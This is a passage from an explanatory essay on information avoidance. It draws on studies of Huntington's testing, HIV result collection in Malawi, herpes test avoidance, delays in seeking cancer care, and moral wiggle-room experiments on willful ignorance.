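Since 1993 laboratories have been able to count the repeats in a blood sample. According to *Huntington's disease*, a 2024 primer for physicians, unaffected people typically have 18 to 20 repeats, and the disease can occur from 36 upward. According to *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease*, anyone with more than 39 will develop it if they live long enough, and a normal count rules it out. Only the few results from 36 to 39 leave doubt about whether someone will develop the disease. People with more repeats tend to have symptoms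 earlier, but carriers still can't learn from the test when they will fall ill or how fast they will decline.

### Who takes the test

The most detailed evidence on people who decline the test comes from *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013). The paper uses records from PHAROS, a study that followed 1,001 people at about 40 sites in the United States and Canada from 1999 to 2010. Everyone who enrolled had a parent or other close relative with the disease and had not taken the test. About every nine months, participants answered questions about their lives and their own risk, and an investigator examined them for early signs, such as an unsteady gait. Investigators rated how likely each person was to have the disease but did not tell participants their ratings.

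Over the ten years, about 7 percent of the participants took the test, and about 5 percent did so before showing any signs of the disease. The laboratory charged $200 to $300 for the test, and consultations might double the total.

Estimates from elsewhere are higher. *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington's disease* (2026) puts uptake at 17.4 to 24 percent of people at risk. The lower figure covers British tests only up to 2014 and counts everyone at risk who had ever taken the test, whereas PHAROS left out people who had taken it before the study began. This difference in counting can't explain the whole gap if Oster and colleagues are right that only 5 to 10 percent of people at risk ever take the test before they have symptoms. But in all these estimates, most people at risk decline the test.

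In PHAROS, testing became more common as the risk rose. People were most likely to take the test when the investigator had just seen unmistakable signs of the disease, and they also tended to take it when their signs worsened. People who reach their late fifties without symptoms have only about a 4 percent chance of carrying the mutation, yet they were no more likely than younger people to confirm this by testing.

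People are far more likely to take the test after they notice symptoms, when they have little left to learn from it. In COHORT, another study of families with the disease, 75 percent of untested people who noticed symptoms then took the test for confirmation. If people wanted the test only to help them plan, one would expect them to take it years earlier, when the result could still change their plans.

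### What untested people believed and how they planned

At each visit, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to carry the mutation. Those with few signs of the disease averaged about 40, not far below their true risk of about 50 percent. But the answers hardly changed as signs appeared. Among untested people in whom investigators saw certain signs, the average answer was 52, and 11 percent said they had no chance of carrying the mutation. Overall, people whose actual risk was 10 points higher gave estimates only about 1 point higher.

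Participants also reported major events of the past year. Oster and colleagues compared untested people with known carriers, who had learned their status from a test or from symptoms, and with known noncarriers. In a given year, known carriers were about 6 percentage points more likely than noncarriers to retire, 16 points more likely to report a major financial change and 12 points more likely to change what they did for recreation. They also divorced more often. Among people under 40, carriers reported more pregnancies, perhaps because they wanted children while they were still well, but this result comes from very few people.

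Untested people behaved like noncarriers. If they had planned for a 50 percent risk, one would expect them as a group to fall about halfway between carriers and noncarriers. Averaged over the five kinds of event, the known carriers' rate was about 10 points above the noncarriers', while untested people without signs were within 1 point of the noncarriers. Even untested people whose signs implied a risk above 90 percent were only about 2 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

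Untested people without signs of the disease clearly retired at the same rate as noncarriers. Those with the strongest signs retired somewhat more often, but less often than known carriers. For pregnancy, divorce and finances taken one at a time, the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether untested people acted like noncarriers or fell halfway between noncarriers and known carriers. The survey also didn't record what each "major financial change" was, so its data can't show whether untested people saved more or less than they would have if they had known their status.

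The test result more clearly changes decisions about education. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, used the COHORT records to compare people who had taken the test before age 30 and before any symptoms. Carriers and noncarriers had faced the same risk before the test, but those who learned that they carried the mutation were about 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. At 25, a carrier without symptoms can expect to live to about 60 and a noncarrier to about 80, so a carrier has much less time to benefit from a degree. Among people who took the test at older ages, when most had finished their education, college completion did not differ between the two groups.

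People who developed symptoms early made similar choices. Those whose symptoms began between 17 and 24 were 14 percentage points less likely to start college than people who had no symptoms by 35, and 33 points less likely to finish. People who knew they were carriers were also less likely to quit smoking, which makes sense if they expected to die before they could get lung cancer. People who choose to take the test may be those most inclined to act on it, so testing could have a smaller effect on everyone else. But the test result is useful for decisions, and by Good's theorem someone who cared only about making good decisions would want it.

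### Choosing a comforting belief

In Kőszegi's model of the anxious patient, she may refuse a diagnosis, but until she gets one she believes the true odds. That does not fit a person with plain symptoms who says she has no chance of being ill. Oster and colleagues therefore turned to the optimal expectations model, which the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker published in 2005. In this model, a person holds whatever belief gives her the best total of comfort now and results later. Applied to the test, it works as follows:

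1. She decides whether to take the test. If she takes it, she must believe the result.
2. If she has not taken it, she can settle on any belief about her risk. She then has to make the plans that are best according to that belief, and she feels hope or dread about the future it implies.
3. The truth comes out, and she lives with the plans she made.

Optimism is pleasant in the second step but can be harmful in the third. For example, suppose a healthy life with suitable plans is worth 100 and a life with the disease and suitable plans is worth 0. Suppose also that planning for the wrong future lowers either value by 90, and that looking forward to a future is worth 80 percent as much as living it.

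Suppose a woman with a 50 percent risk has not taken the test. If she believes she is healthy, anticipation gives her 80 units. Later she has an even chance of 100 or −90, which averages 5, so her average total is 85. If she takes the test, she has an even chance of good news, which gives her 80 + 100 = 180, or bad news, which gives her 0. That averages 90, so the test raises her average total by 5. If counseling, travel and waiting take away 6 units, she stays untested and plans for a long, healthy life.

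She would choose differently if she had to believe the true odds. Without the test, either plan would then be worth 5 on average, and looking forward to it would add 4, for a total of 9. The test would be worth 81 to her. Ignorance is attractive in this model because it leaves her free to believe she is well.

Now suppose symptoms appear and her risk rises to 90 percent.

| | Risk 50 percent | Risk 90 percent |
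|---|---|---|
| No test: anticipation | 80 | 80 |
| No test: later life | 5 | −71 |
| No test: total | 85 | 9 |
| Test: anticipation | 40 | 8 |
| Test: later life | 50 | 10 |
| Test: total | 90 | 18 |
| Gain from the test | 5 | 9 |

Believing she is healthy is as pleasant as before, but her plans are now very likely to be wrong. The gain from the test has risen to 9, which is more than its cost of 6, so she takes it. In general, if $p$ is her risk, $\Omega$ the loss from planning for health when she is ill, $\delta$ the weight she gives to anticipation, and $C$ the cost of the test, the test is worth

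$$p\,(\Omega - \delta) - C.$$

The formula applies as long as she would believe she is healthy if she skipped the test. In this example, she would believe this up to a risk of about 92 percent. If $\delta$ is larger than $\Omega$, comfort matters more to her than good plans, and she refuses even a free test, whatever her risk.

The model also helps explain why people get tested to confirm an illness. Someone whose symptoms have already convinced her that she is ill has no comforting belief left to protect, so even a small benefit can justify the test. Oster and colleagues had to add such a benefit to the model, for example proof of illness for a disability claim.

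Some details of the model fit the evidence less well. The woman in the example believes her risk is zero, whereas untested participants with few signs put theirs at about 40 percent on average. In the example, the gain from the test falls again once the risk exceeds 92 percent, but people with the most certain signs were the most likely to take it. Many of them may not have noticed the signs that investigators saw, in which case they had weaker evidence. The model also uses the true risk to select a belief, which the person then treats as true. Oster and colleagues don't suggest that anyone does this deliberately. A person could arrive at the same belief by ignoring signs that contradict it.

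How much the cost of the test matters depends on how many people would refuse even a free one. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011), in a draft of *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, fitted the model to the PHAROS data and estimated that a costless test would raise uptake only from 5 to 10 percent. That estimate depends on the model being right and on their assumption that the test costs people little to begin with.

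### Insurance, counseling and the lack of a treatment

Insurance is one possible reason to decline the test. The Huntington's Disease Society of America warns in its *AMT 130 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that in the United States a positive result can affect eligibility for life, disability and long-term care insurance. Many Americans paid for the test themselves even though their health insurance would have covered it, probably to keep the result private.

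Oster and colleagues respond that Canada's public health and disability plans remove some of the worry about losing insurance, yet only about 7 percent of Canadian participants took the test before symptoms, compared with 5 percent of Americans. Public plans don't remove concerns about life insurance, though, and the two countries may differ in other ways. In Britain, insurers may ask for the result only when someone wants more than £500,000 of cover, and uptake there seems to be higher than in the United States. Fear of losing insurance may therefore deter some people, but most people at risk of the disease don't take the test even where the law limits insurers' use of the result.

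Counseling also takes time and effort. British clinics usually hold several consultations before the test to make sure that people understand it and could cope with a bad result. When they enrolled, PHAROS participants rated the importance of various reasons for not having taken the test. Sixty percent said that preferring to live with uncertainty was important, compared with 20 percent for the financial cost and 8 percent for the length of the process.

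Some people also decline the test because of their families. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (2026) lists worries about the effect on children among the common reasons for declining, along with fear of a bad result. One person's result can also reveal a relative's. If a woman whose grandfather had the disease tests positive, the parent on that side almost certainly carries the mutation too, and that parent may never have wanted to know. If she declines the test to keep her parent from finding out, her decision may have little to do with dread of her own result.

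The physicians' primer gives the lack of a treatment as the main reason that under 20 percent of people at risk ask for the test. Without a treatment the result is less useful, but carriers who know their status do change their education and retirement plans. Even if the result were useless, that alone would not explain why someone prefers not to know it, as was also true in James Watson's case.

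A person might also plan for good health without being optimistic, if retiring too early is much worse than retiring too late. Someone with a 90 percent risk is nine times as likely to be ill as to be healthy, so planning for health makes sense for her only if wrongly planning for illness would be at least nine times as bad as wrongly planning for health. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire, or have children, too early or too late. Opinion was about evenly divided on both questions. The survey didn't measure how much worse one mistake would be, and people from affected families may feel differently, so it casts doubt on this explanation without ruling it out. The explanation also wouldn't account for people with obvious symptoms who say they have no chance of being ill.

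### Impaired awareness caused by the disease

Such people might be unaware of their symptoms. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease damages parts of the brain that people need to recognize their own impairments. Neurologists call this lack of awareness anosognosia. Unlike denial, it doesn't depend on a wish to avoid bad news. In extreme cases, a person paralyzed on one side after a brain injury insists that nothing is wrong.

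Klinowski and Paulsen review existing studies of patients and carriers. In a 1996 study, Huntington patients overrated their abilities more than patients with other neurological conditions did, and those who overrated themselves most did worst on tests of brain function. Later studies found that patients misjudged their own difficulties but could judge other people's accurately, so they could still recognize the symptoms in general. In a 2013 study of people who knew they carried the mutation, half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first.

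Klinowski and Paulsen conclude that, among carriers, avoidance and optimism may come partly from the disease and partly from a wish for comfort. They accept the optimal expectations model as a good description of people at risk who don't carry the mutation, but find that it conflicts with the data for people with advanced signs. In the model, the share of people who put their risk at zero can never grow as the true risk rises. In PHAROS, that share was highest among people with the most visible symptoms.

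Oster and colleagues considered whether mental symptoms might confuse people. They answered that estimates of risk did not rise even among people with mild signs, and that confusion should not consistently make people too hopeful. The first point is some evidence against impaired awareness, but studies have found reduced awareness in carriers years before diagnosis. The second does not rule out impaired awareness, which would make people too hopeful.

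Impaired awareness is a good explanation for some of the most extreme optimism in PHAROS, but a poor one for the low rate of testing. The studies that Klinowski and Paulsen review mostly concern awareness of symptoms, and someone can overlook her symptoms while knowing that her parent had the disease. People without signs already know that their risk is about 50 percent, and about half of the younger ones don't carry the mutation, so brain damage can't explain why these noncarriers decline the test.

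### Distress after a result

*Living with Risk, Aging with Uncertainty* (Mariano Juárez, 2025) reviews 22 studies of people who know their genetic risk but have no diagnosis. Some people who learn that they carry the mutation begin to grieve for the life they expect to lose. Some constantly watch their bodies for early signs, and a dropped cup or a forgotten name can frighten them. Others cope by finding out more, seeking support or coming to accept their future. Many of the studies rely on interviews or individual cases, so they don't establish how common these reactions are.

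Not knowing can be distressing too. The 2026 paper on psychological interventions reports that depression and anxiety are often elevated in people who don't know their status and in carriers without symptoms. It adds that the disease can affect the mental health of people who have learned that they don't carry the mutation.

People who choose the test often do so to end the uncertainty, according to *It's being part of the big picture*, a study of volunteers in Huntington research. They are probably the people who find waiting hardest, and clinics prepare them for bad news. Even if most of them cope well with the result, someone who lives comfortably with a 50 percent risk might not. Carriers who get a bad result also face a new uncertainty about when the disease will begin and how severe it will be, as Rensink, Schermer and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring mutation carriers' preferences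 regarding onset and progression of disease predictions*.

### The prospect of a treatment

Huntington disease may soon have its first treatment to slow its progression. AMT-130, a gene therapy from uniQure, uses a harmless virus to carry genetic material into the brain, where it reduces production of the huntingtin protein. Surgeons deliver it in a single operation. In September 2025, *Huntington’s Disease gene therapy shows 75 per cent slowing of disease progression*, from UCLH, one of the hospitals running the trial, reported that the disease had progressed 75 percent more slowly over three years.

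This result comes from comparing only 12 people who received the high dose with similar patients from a separate study, rather than with a randomized control group (European Huntington's Disease Network, 2025). After four years, the estimate had dropped to 44 percent and was no longer statistically significant (HDBuzz, *AMT-130 at Four Years*, 2026).

As of December 2026, no regulator has approved the treatment. uniQure applied for approval in the United States and Britain in September. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the application for review in November and aims to decide by May 1, 2027. The company is preparing a larger trial with about 200 participants, two thirds of whom will receive the treatment.

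Whether the prospect of a treatment has led more people to take the test is not yet known. The main uptake estimates predate the trial results, and no testing program appears to have published newer ones. The gene therapy AMT-130 also gives healthy people at risk only a limited reason to find out now, because the trial enrolled people in the early stages of the disease and doesn't show whether treatment before symptoms would help. They could wait for the first symptoms before taking the test, although people with impaired awareness might miss those symptoms and lose valuable time.

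A treatment that worked best before symptoms would change the choice much more. Suppose it raised the value of life with the disease from 0 to 40 in the earlier example, but only for people who knew they were carriers. For a woman with a 50 percent risk, bad news would be worth 32 + 40 = 72 instead of 0, and the test would be worth 126 on average. Not taking the test would still be worth 85, so the gain from testing would rise from 5 to 41. Even someone who valued anticipation as much as life, and who would refuse a free test without the treatment, would take it.

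If testing rose after such a treatment arrived, that alone would not confirm the optimal expectations model, because people who cared only about making good decisions would also have more reason to get tested. It would be more informative if many people still declined a cheap test that could lead to years of better health, because neither the lack of a treatment nor a modest wish for comfort could explain their refusal.

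## People who avoid test results they could act on

Someone who declines the test for Huntington disease can't plan as well, but the result would not yet improve their health. Refusing other results can do more harm. Golman and colleagues note that people who learn they have HIV can take drugs that prolong their lives and make them less likely to infect others. People who learn they carry a gene for breast or colon cancer can often prevent the disease or catch it early. If someone refuses such a result out of dread, the dread must outweigh the medical benefit for them. But many people who never learn a result may only have found it too much trouble to get.

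### Collecting HIV results in Malawi

Thornton (2008), in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, measured how much a little money or a shorter walk changes people's willingness to learn their test results. In 2004, nurses went door to door in about 120 villages in rural Malawi, offering free tests for HIV and three other sexually transmitted infections. The HIV test used a mouth swab, and 91 percent of people agreed to it. The results took two to four months. People then had about a week to get them in private from a nurse in a tent near their village.

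In Thornton's study, each person gave a sample, then drew a token at random from a bag and received either nothing or a voucher worth up to three dollars, which they could cash only after hearing a result. The average draw, including the zeros, was worth about a day's wage. Thornton also chose the tent sites at random, so the length of the walk did not depend on how much people wanted to know. The walk averaged two kilometers.

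Among people who drew a zero, 34 percent collected their results. A voucher of any size raised the share by 43 percentage points, and the smallest ones, worth about a tenth of a day's wage, roughly doubled it. Each further dollar added about 9 points. People who lived more than 1.5 kilometers from a tent were about 4 points less likely to go than those who lived closer. In some areas, the first tents were more than nine kilometers from people's homes, and nobody came for several days, so the team had to move the tents.

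Thornton concludes that fear and stigma, "if they exist at all", are barriers that a small payment easily overcomes. Two other results support this. People who thought they probably had HIV were no less likely to collect their results than people who thought they didn't, and people who expected treatment to reach their area within five years were no more likely to do so than others. However, people who did have HIV were about 5 percentage points less likely to collect their results, and 11 points less likely in the district with the most infections. Some may have suspected they were infected and stayed away, but others may have been too ill to walk.

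The result was also less useful in Malawi in 2004 than it would be today, because few people there could get HIV drugs. Its main use was to protect others. About two months after the results came out, interviewers visited people in two of the three districts, gave them 30 cents and offered them cheap condoms. Among people with HIV who had a sexual partner, those who had learned their status were about three times as likely to buy condoms as those who had not. But they bought only about two more condoms each, and the estimates are rough because fewer than 75 people with HIV were interviewed. Among people without HIV, those who had learned their status were no more likely to buy condoms. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Demand for and Impact of Learning HIV Status in Malawi*, most people's behavior did not change much in the long term either. If people expected to do little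 with the result, many may have skipped the tent because they did not think the result was worth the walk.

Practical obstacles also seem to explain much of the failure to collect HIV results elsewhere. In the American survey by Sullivan and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the people who never went back said they were afraid of the result, though the survey could not count people who were too frightened to take the test. The share of people who fail to return also varies more from place to place than dread of HIV alone is likely to. *Failure to Return for Posttest Counseling and HIV Test Results* reports that about 14 percent of clients at centers in Douala, Cameroon, never collected their results, and that the share was only slightly higher, at 16 percent, among those who had HIV. *Returning for HIV Test Results* reviews studies in which 24 percent of people in an American study failed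 to return, compared with 75 percent in a study of men in Thailand who have sex with men.

### Paying not to know about herpes

In Malawi, people stayed at home whether they wanted to avoid the result or the walk. Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, designed an experiment that separates these two motives. They offered 194 people, mostly students at colleges in Claremont, California, tests for two herpes viruses: HSV-1, which usually causes cold sores, and HSV-2, which usually causes genital herpes. Doctors can't cure either virus, but people who test positive can take a daily drug that makes them less likely to infect a partner.

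Participants read about both viruses and then made six choices. One was between $11 with a test for HSV-2 and $1 without it. Another was between $11 without the test and $1 with it, and the other four were similar. Each person had about a one in ten chance of giving blood at the end, in which case one of their six choices, picked at random, would count.

Ganguly told WGBH's *Why we think ignorance is bliss even when it hurts our health* (2014) that if students declined the test, the team would still draw their blood and "pour it down the sink" in front of them. An outside laboratory would send participants their results in whatever way they chose, so they did not have to come back. The laboratory would not share the results with the researchers or the participants' doctors. Anyone who tested positive could talk to a doctor for free.

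To see what this design measures, let $V$ be the value to a person of the better decisions she could make with the result, $a$ her dislike of knowing it, $c$ the trouble of getting it, and $m$ any payment for getting it, all in dollars. She gets the result if

$$V + m > a + c.$$

The vouchers in Malawi changed $m$ and the tents changed $c$, so Thornton could see how attendance responded to each. But someone who stayed at home might have done so because $a$ or $c$ was large or because $V$ was small. In the herpes experiment, $c$ was the same for people who took the test and people who refused it, so it cancels out. For someone who gave up $10 to avoid the test, $a - V$ must have been more than $10, so her price of ignorance was at least $10 plus whatever the result would have been worth to her.

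The figures of 5 percent for HSV-1 and 16 percent for HSV-2 come from the 96 people who made these choices before taking part in an unrelated lottery experiment. Among all 194 participants, the shares were 7 and 12 percent, a smaller difference in the same direction. On average, participants thought they had a 34 percent chance of carrying HSV-1 and a 10 percent chance of carrying HSV-2. They were more likely to pay to avoid the HSV-2 result even though they thought they were less likely to have that virus, and 93 percent thought it was the worse one to have. This suggests that they cared more about how bad the news could be than about how likely it was.

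Twenty-three percent of participants gave up $10 to get the HSV-1 test and 25 percent to get the HSV-2 test, and fewer gave up $10 to avoid either test. Most participants did neither, so getting or avoiding a test was worth less than $10 to them.

A survey alone would have identified a different group of people as avoiders. Ganguly and Tasoff later asked participants whether they would like to know if they had herpes. Of the 25 respondents who had given up money to avoid a test, 15 said yes. Some may have wanted to know eventually but not that month, or thought yes was the respectable answer. A few had also paid to get one of the tests, and some may have misread the choices. Another 33 respondents said they would rather not know, but 23 of them had not been willing to give up $10 to avoid testing.

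Choices with money at stake show how strong a preference is but not the reason for it, so Ganguly and Tasoff asked avoiders for their reasons. Nine of the ten avoiders who said they didn't want to know chose stress or anxiety as a reason. Five also worried that other people would find out, despite the promise of confidentiality, and four did not want to feel responsible for infecting someone.

Fear did not predict avoidance as closely when the choice was hypothetical. In another of their experiments, 236 people online read about two versions of an invented, incurable disease. They rated one version much more frightening than the other, 6.1 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale, but about 15 percent said they would avoid the test for each version.

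### Cancer genes and cancer symptoms

Herpes is rarely dangerous, but refusing news about cancer can be fatal. Harmful mutations in the BRCA genes greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A carrier can have frequent scans, or have surgeons remove the at-risk tissue before cancer develops. For people who inherit a high risk of colon cancer, doctors can find and remove growths before they become cancerous.

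Kőszegi cites two studies from the 1990s by Caryn Lerman and colleagues, who offered genetic tests to people at high risk of cancer. Forty percent declined the test for breast and ovarian cancer, and 57 percent declined to learn their result for a type of colon cancer. The results were free and immediately available, and the researchers guaranteed anonymity, so Kőszegi sees no strategic reason to refuse. But anonymity may not have reassured everyone. An insurer could still have asked applicants what they knew, and the federal law limiting health insurers' use of genetic results dates only from 2008. Doctors also knew less then about how well preventive surgery works. The rates could be quite different today.

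People also put off seeing a doctor about symptoms they already have. Kőszegi cites a review of 12 studies, which found that 34 percent of women with symptoms of breast cancer waited at least three months. In another study, the typical melanoma patient waited two months after noticing a suspicious mark. Some of these people didn't think the problem was serious, while others were afraid or hoped it would go away. Strangely, the people with the most to gain from seeing a doctor sometimes waited longer. Women whose breast symptoms were getting worse waited longer than women whose symptoms were steady or fading, and women with a relative who had had breast cancer waited longer than women without one.

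In Kőszegi's model, the same pattern can arise because bad news hurts an anxious patient more than equally good news pleases her. Suppose a woman finds a lump in her breast. If it is harmless, her future health is 100. If it is cancer, her future health is 40 with prompt treatment and 0 without. Her present feelings equal the health she expects, except that each point below 80 counts three times. If she knew she had cancer and would get prompt treatment, her feelings would be at 80 − 3 × 40 = −40.

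The table shows how she would feel on average if she stayed away or saw the doctor. In the last column, a better treatment raises her health with cancer from 40 to 60, but only if the doctor finds the cancer early.

| Chance of cancer | Stays away | Sees the doctor | Sees the doctor, better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90 | 86 | 92 |
| 20 percent | 80 | 72 | 84 |
| 30 percent | 50 | 58 | 76 |

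In this example, a patient has a lump with a 10 percent chance of being cancer. Seeing the doctor would raise her expected health from 90 to 94, but she stays away because going would make her feel worse on average. As the lump grows and the chance rises to 20 percent, she becomes more reluctant. She goes only once the chance passes 25 percent, when staying away has itself become frightening.

Better treatment brings her in at every level of risk in the table, because it makes the visit more useful and the bad news less bad. But making the news less bad is not enough by itself. If the new treatment worked nearly as well on a cancer found late, giving her a future health of 50, then at a 10 percent risk she would feel 95 by staying away and only 92 by going. The advantage of going early, not simply the quality of the treatment, draws an anxious patient to the doctor.

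Wu (2003) found some support for the model in two large American surveys. People in poorer health had flu shots and cholesterol tests more often than healthier people did, but they were screened less often for breast, cervical and prostate cancer. People learn nothing about their health from a flu shot. They do from a cholesterol test, but the news is seldom terrible and doctors can usually treat the problem. A cancer screen can bring very bad news, and people who are already ill may have more reason to expect it. They may also see less to gain from finding a cancer if they think another illness will kill them first. Wu reports some evidence that fear and anxiety play a role, but the pattern doesn't rule out this other explanation.

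### Who avoids medical information

If fear keeps patients away only up to a point, results should differ between groups on whether people who feel more threatened avoid more. Across 19 studies, Offer and colleagues found correlations between perceived threat and avoidance that ranged from −0.42 to 0.28 and averaged zero. This is compatible with Kőszegi's model but doesn't confirm it, because the average would also be zero if threat didn't matter at all and the studies differed for other reasons. Anxiety was weakly linked to avoidance, with an average correlation of 0.14, and in some studies anxious people avoided less.

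Of the 19 characteristics the researchers examined, 16 had a reliable link with avoidance. The strongest link was with the belief that an illness carries a stigma (0.36), though only three studies measured it. People also avoided information more if they felt overloaded with it (0.26), and less if they felt able to manage their own health (−0.28) or trusted doctors and the medical system (−0.25). People with jobs, health insurance, more education and higher incomes avoided it somewhat less. Gender made no difference, nor did race or ethnicity in the American studies that recorded them.

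None of these links is strong. Even a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13 percent of the differences between people. Several of the links also suggest obstacles rather than a wish for ignorance, since an uninsured person who doesn't go to a doctor may be unable to pay. The two can occur together. According to *Colorectal cancer information avoidance*, people who avoid information about colorectal cancer are less likely to have up-to-date screening and tend to face more of the known practical barriers to it. Ralph Hertwig, one of Offer's coauthors, described a deliberate choice not to know as "one possibility" in the Max Planck Society's *One in three people avoid information about their own health*.

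Offer and colleagues put avoidance at 29 percent for cancer and 32 percent for HIV, higher than for diabetes but lower than for Huntington's and Alzheimer's. Avoidance therefore seems more common when doctors can do less. Both Kőszegi's model and the standard view that people seek information for its uses predict this order. But the margins of error overlap widely. The true rate could be anywhere from 13 to 36 percent for diabetes and from 26 to 55 percent for Huntington's. The studies also mixed students, patients and people at high risk, so the order may partly reflect whom the researchers asked.

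Alzheimer's could eventually provide a better test, because the same disease once had no treatment that slowed it and now has two. American regulators approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024 for people with early symptoms, and both drugs modestly slow their decline. The apoE result that James Watson refused now has a medical use, since people with two copies of the risky variant are more likely to have brain swelling or bleeding from these drugs. But a healthy person can wait for symptoms before finding out which variant she has, so under the model she has little new reason to ask. Offer and colleagues' estimate for Alzheimer's is too imprecise to show whether anything has changed.

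### What payments and shorter trips can show

In Malawi, the small payment that persuaded people to learn their results may only have covered the trip, so its effect doesn't show whether they minded knowing. Walking two kilometers each way takes about an hour, and the smallest voucher was worth about a tenth of a day's wage, so for many people the voucher would roughly make up for the walk. In the terms above, a small $m$ was enough because $a + c - V$ was small, and $c$ alone could account for that gap.

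Compensation for the walk can't be the whole explanation, because ten cents had a larger effect than living farther away. Thornton suggests that a voucher also gave people an excuse. Neighbors might take a visit to the tent as a sign that someone had had risky sex, but a person with a voucher could say she was going for the money. In the largely Muslim district of Balaka, where women may be less free to travel, women without a voucher were less likely than men to go, while women with one were as likely to go as men. These people were deterred by what others would think or allow rather than by the result itself.

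Drawing a zero may also have discouraged people. One woman who drew a zero said she had not gone for her result because "there was nothing for me there". If many others felt the same way, more than 34 percent might have come without any mention of money. Some people came only for the money. Among unmarried people with a voucher, those who said they had never had sex seemed more likely to come than the rest, though the difference could be due to chance.

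Procrastination is harder to separate from the other explanations. A person who means to collect a result but always puts it off will miss it without ever deciding not to know. The tents were open for only about a week, which limited how long anyone could delay, but some people will miss even a one-week deadline. A voucher would encourage both procrastinators and people who mildly dislike the news to come, so its effect doesn't distinguish between them.

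Rapid tests give better evidence because they remove both the trip and the wait. Thornton notes that close to 100 percent of people stay to hear the result when a clinic offers a rapid test, but only about 65 percent of people tested at clinics across Africa came back for a result that took longer. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that in Malawi rapid testing at home raised take-up more than anything else. Someone who dreads the result can refuse a rapid test at the start, and someone with a firm wish not to know would have little reason to take one, so those who stay are not a fair sample of everyone. Still, most people who skip a second appointment probably don't have a firm wish not to know.

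Payments have worked for other HIV tests too. *Financial incentives to improve uptake of partner services for sexually transmitted infections* describes two trials in Zimbabwe. In one, payments to caregivers led more older children and adolescents to be tested, and in the other, small gifts led more rural couples to be tested together. Lottery prizes are less dependable, and *A 5-Year Review of the Impact of Lottery Incentives on HIV-Related Services* found that their effects varied with the setting, the people and the behavior being encouraged. In Tanzania, according to *Would you test for 5000 Shillings?*, the amount people said they would need to be paid depended on their gender, their risk of HIV and how accurate they thought the test was. The last factor suggests they cared about the information as well as the money.

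There is less evidence on whether changing people's mood or the test itself reduces avoidance. Before participants made their choices about the herpes tests, Ganguly and Tasoff showed half of them a comedy routine by Robin Williams and the other half calm scenes of a national park. The comedy barely improved people's mood and had no clear effect on avoidance. People who happened to be in a better mood were somewhat more likely to pay to avoid the HSV-2 result, perhaps because they had more peace of mind to lose. Schweizer and Szech propose changing the test so that a bad result still leaves some hope, but their argument is theoretical.

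Some people don't collect their results even when the trip is short and they are paid to go. In Malawi, more than a fifth of people with a voucher never came, though Thornton's data can't show how many of them were afraid, busy or away from home. The herpes experiment leaves fewer explanations because its participants had no trip to make or appointment to forget. The minority who gave up $10 to avoid learning their result are the clearest case of people who did not want medical information they could use. Ganguly and Tasoff tested only that price, so nobody knows how many would have given up $100.

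## People who choose not to learn whom their choices harm

Some of the people who gave up $10 to avoid a herpes result said they did not want to feel responsible for infecting someone. The result concerned their own health, but it would also have given them a duty to others. People can make a selfish choice easier by not learning how it affects others, and economists call this willful ignorance. They study it mostly with small sums of money, so that the person choosing has nothing to fear for herself.

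### Six dollars or five

Most of these experiments copy one in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). Each chooser is paired with a stranger and picks either option A, which pays the chooser $6, or option B, which pays the chooser $5. The stranger's payoff depends on which of two versions of the game they are playing.

| | Chooser gets | Stranger gets if interests conflict | Stranger gets if interests agree |
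|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

One group of choosers knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74 percent of them chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger got four more.

The other group went through three steps:

1. The chooser read that the two versions were equally likely. She saw her own $6 and $5 but not what the stranger would get.
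2. She could click a button to find out which version she was playing. The click was free, and the stranger never learned whether she had clicked.
3. She chose A or B.

In this group, 44 percent did not click, and 86 percent of those took the $6. Among the people who clicked and found a conflict, only 25 percent took the $6. These rates imply that if everyone in this group had faced a conflict, about 52 percent would have taken the $6 (38 percent without looking and 14 percent after looking). Among people who knew about the conflict from the start, 26 percent did. Making the information optional therefore roughly doubled the rate of selfish choices.

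It makes sense that people who did not click took the $6, because without knowing the version, picking B loses a dollar for certain and is as likely to harm the stranger as to help. Their decision not to click is harder to explain. Anyone who gives up $1 so that a stranger gets $4 more must value each of the stranger's dollars at 25 cents or more. Suppose a chooser values them at 40 cents. If she takes A without looking, the outcome is worth $6.40 to her if interests conflict and $8 if they agree, or $7.20 on average. If she looks, she can switch to B when interests conflict, which is worth $7, and her average rises to $7.50. The free click is therefore worth 30 cents to her, which is consistent with Good's theorem. Only people who would take the $6 regardless gain nothing from clicking, and they made up about 26 percent of the group that knew. If people cared only about who gets what, no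 more than about 26 percent should have skipped the click.

Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who act fairly do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Uncertainty gives such people "moral wiggle room", the paper's term for a chance to act selfishly without seeming to.

In *Objective and Subjective Compliance*, Spiekermann and Weiss offer a less cynical explanation. Some people may think that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. By that standard, a chooser who hasn't clicked breaks no rule, and the fairness seen in the other group was genuine. Spiekermann himself thinks the standard is too lenient. He argues that a person who can easily learn a fact that would let her act better has a duty to learn it.

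### How often people look away

The result has held up in many later experiments. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replicated it under double-blind conditions. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. Forty percent of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could remain ignorant than when the experimenters gave them the information.

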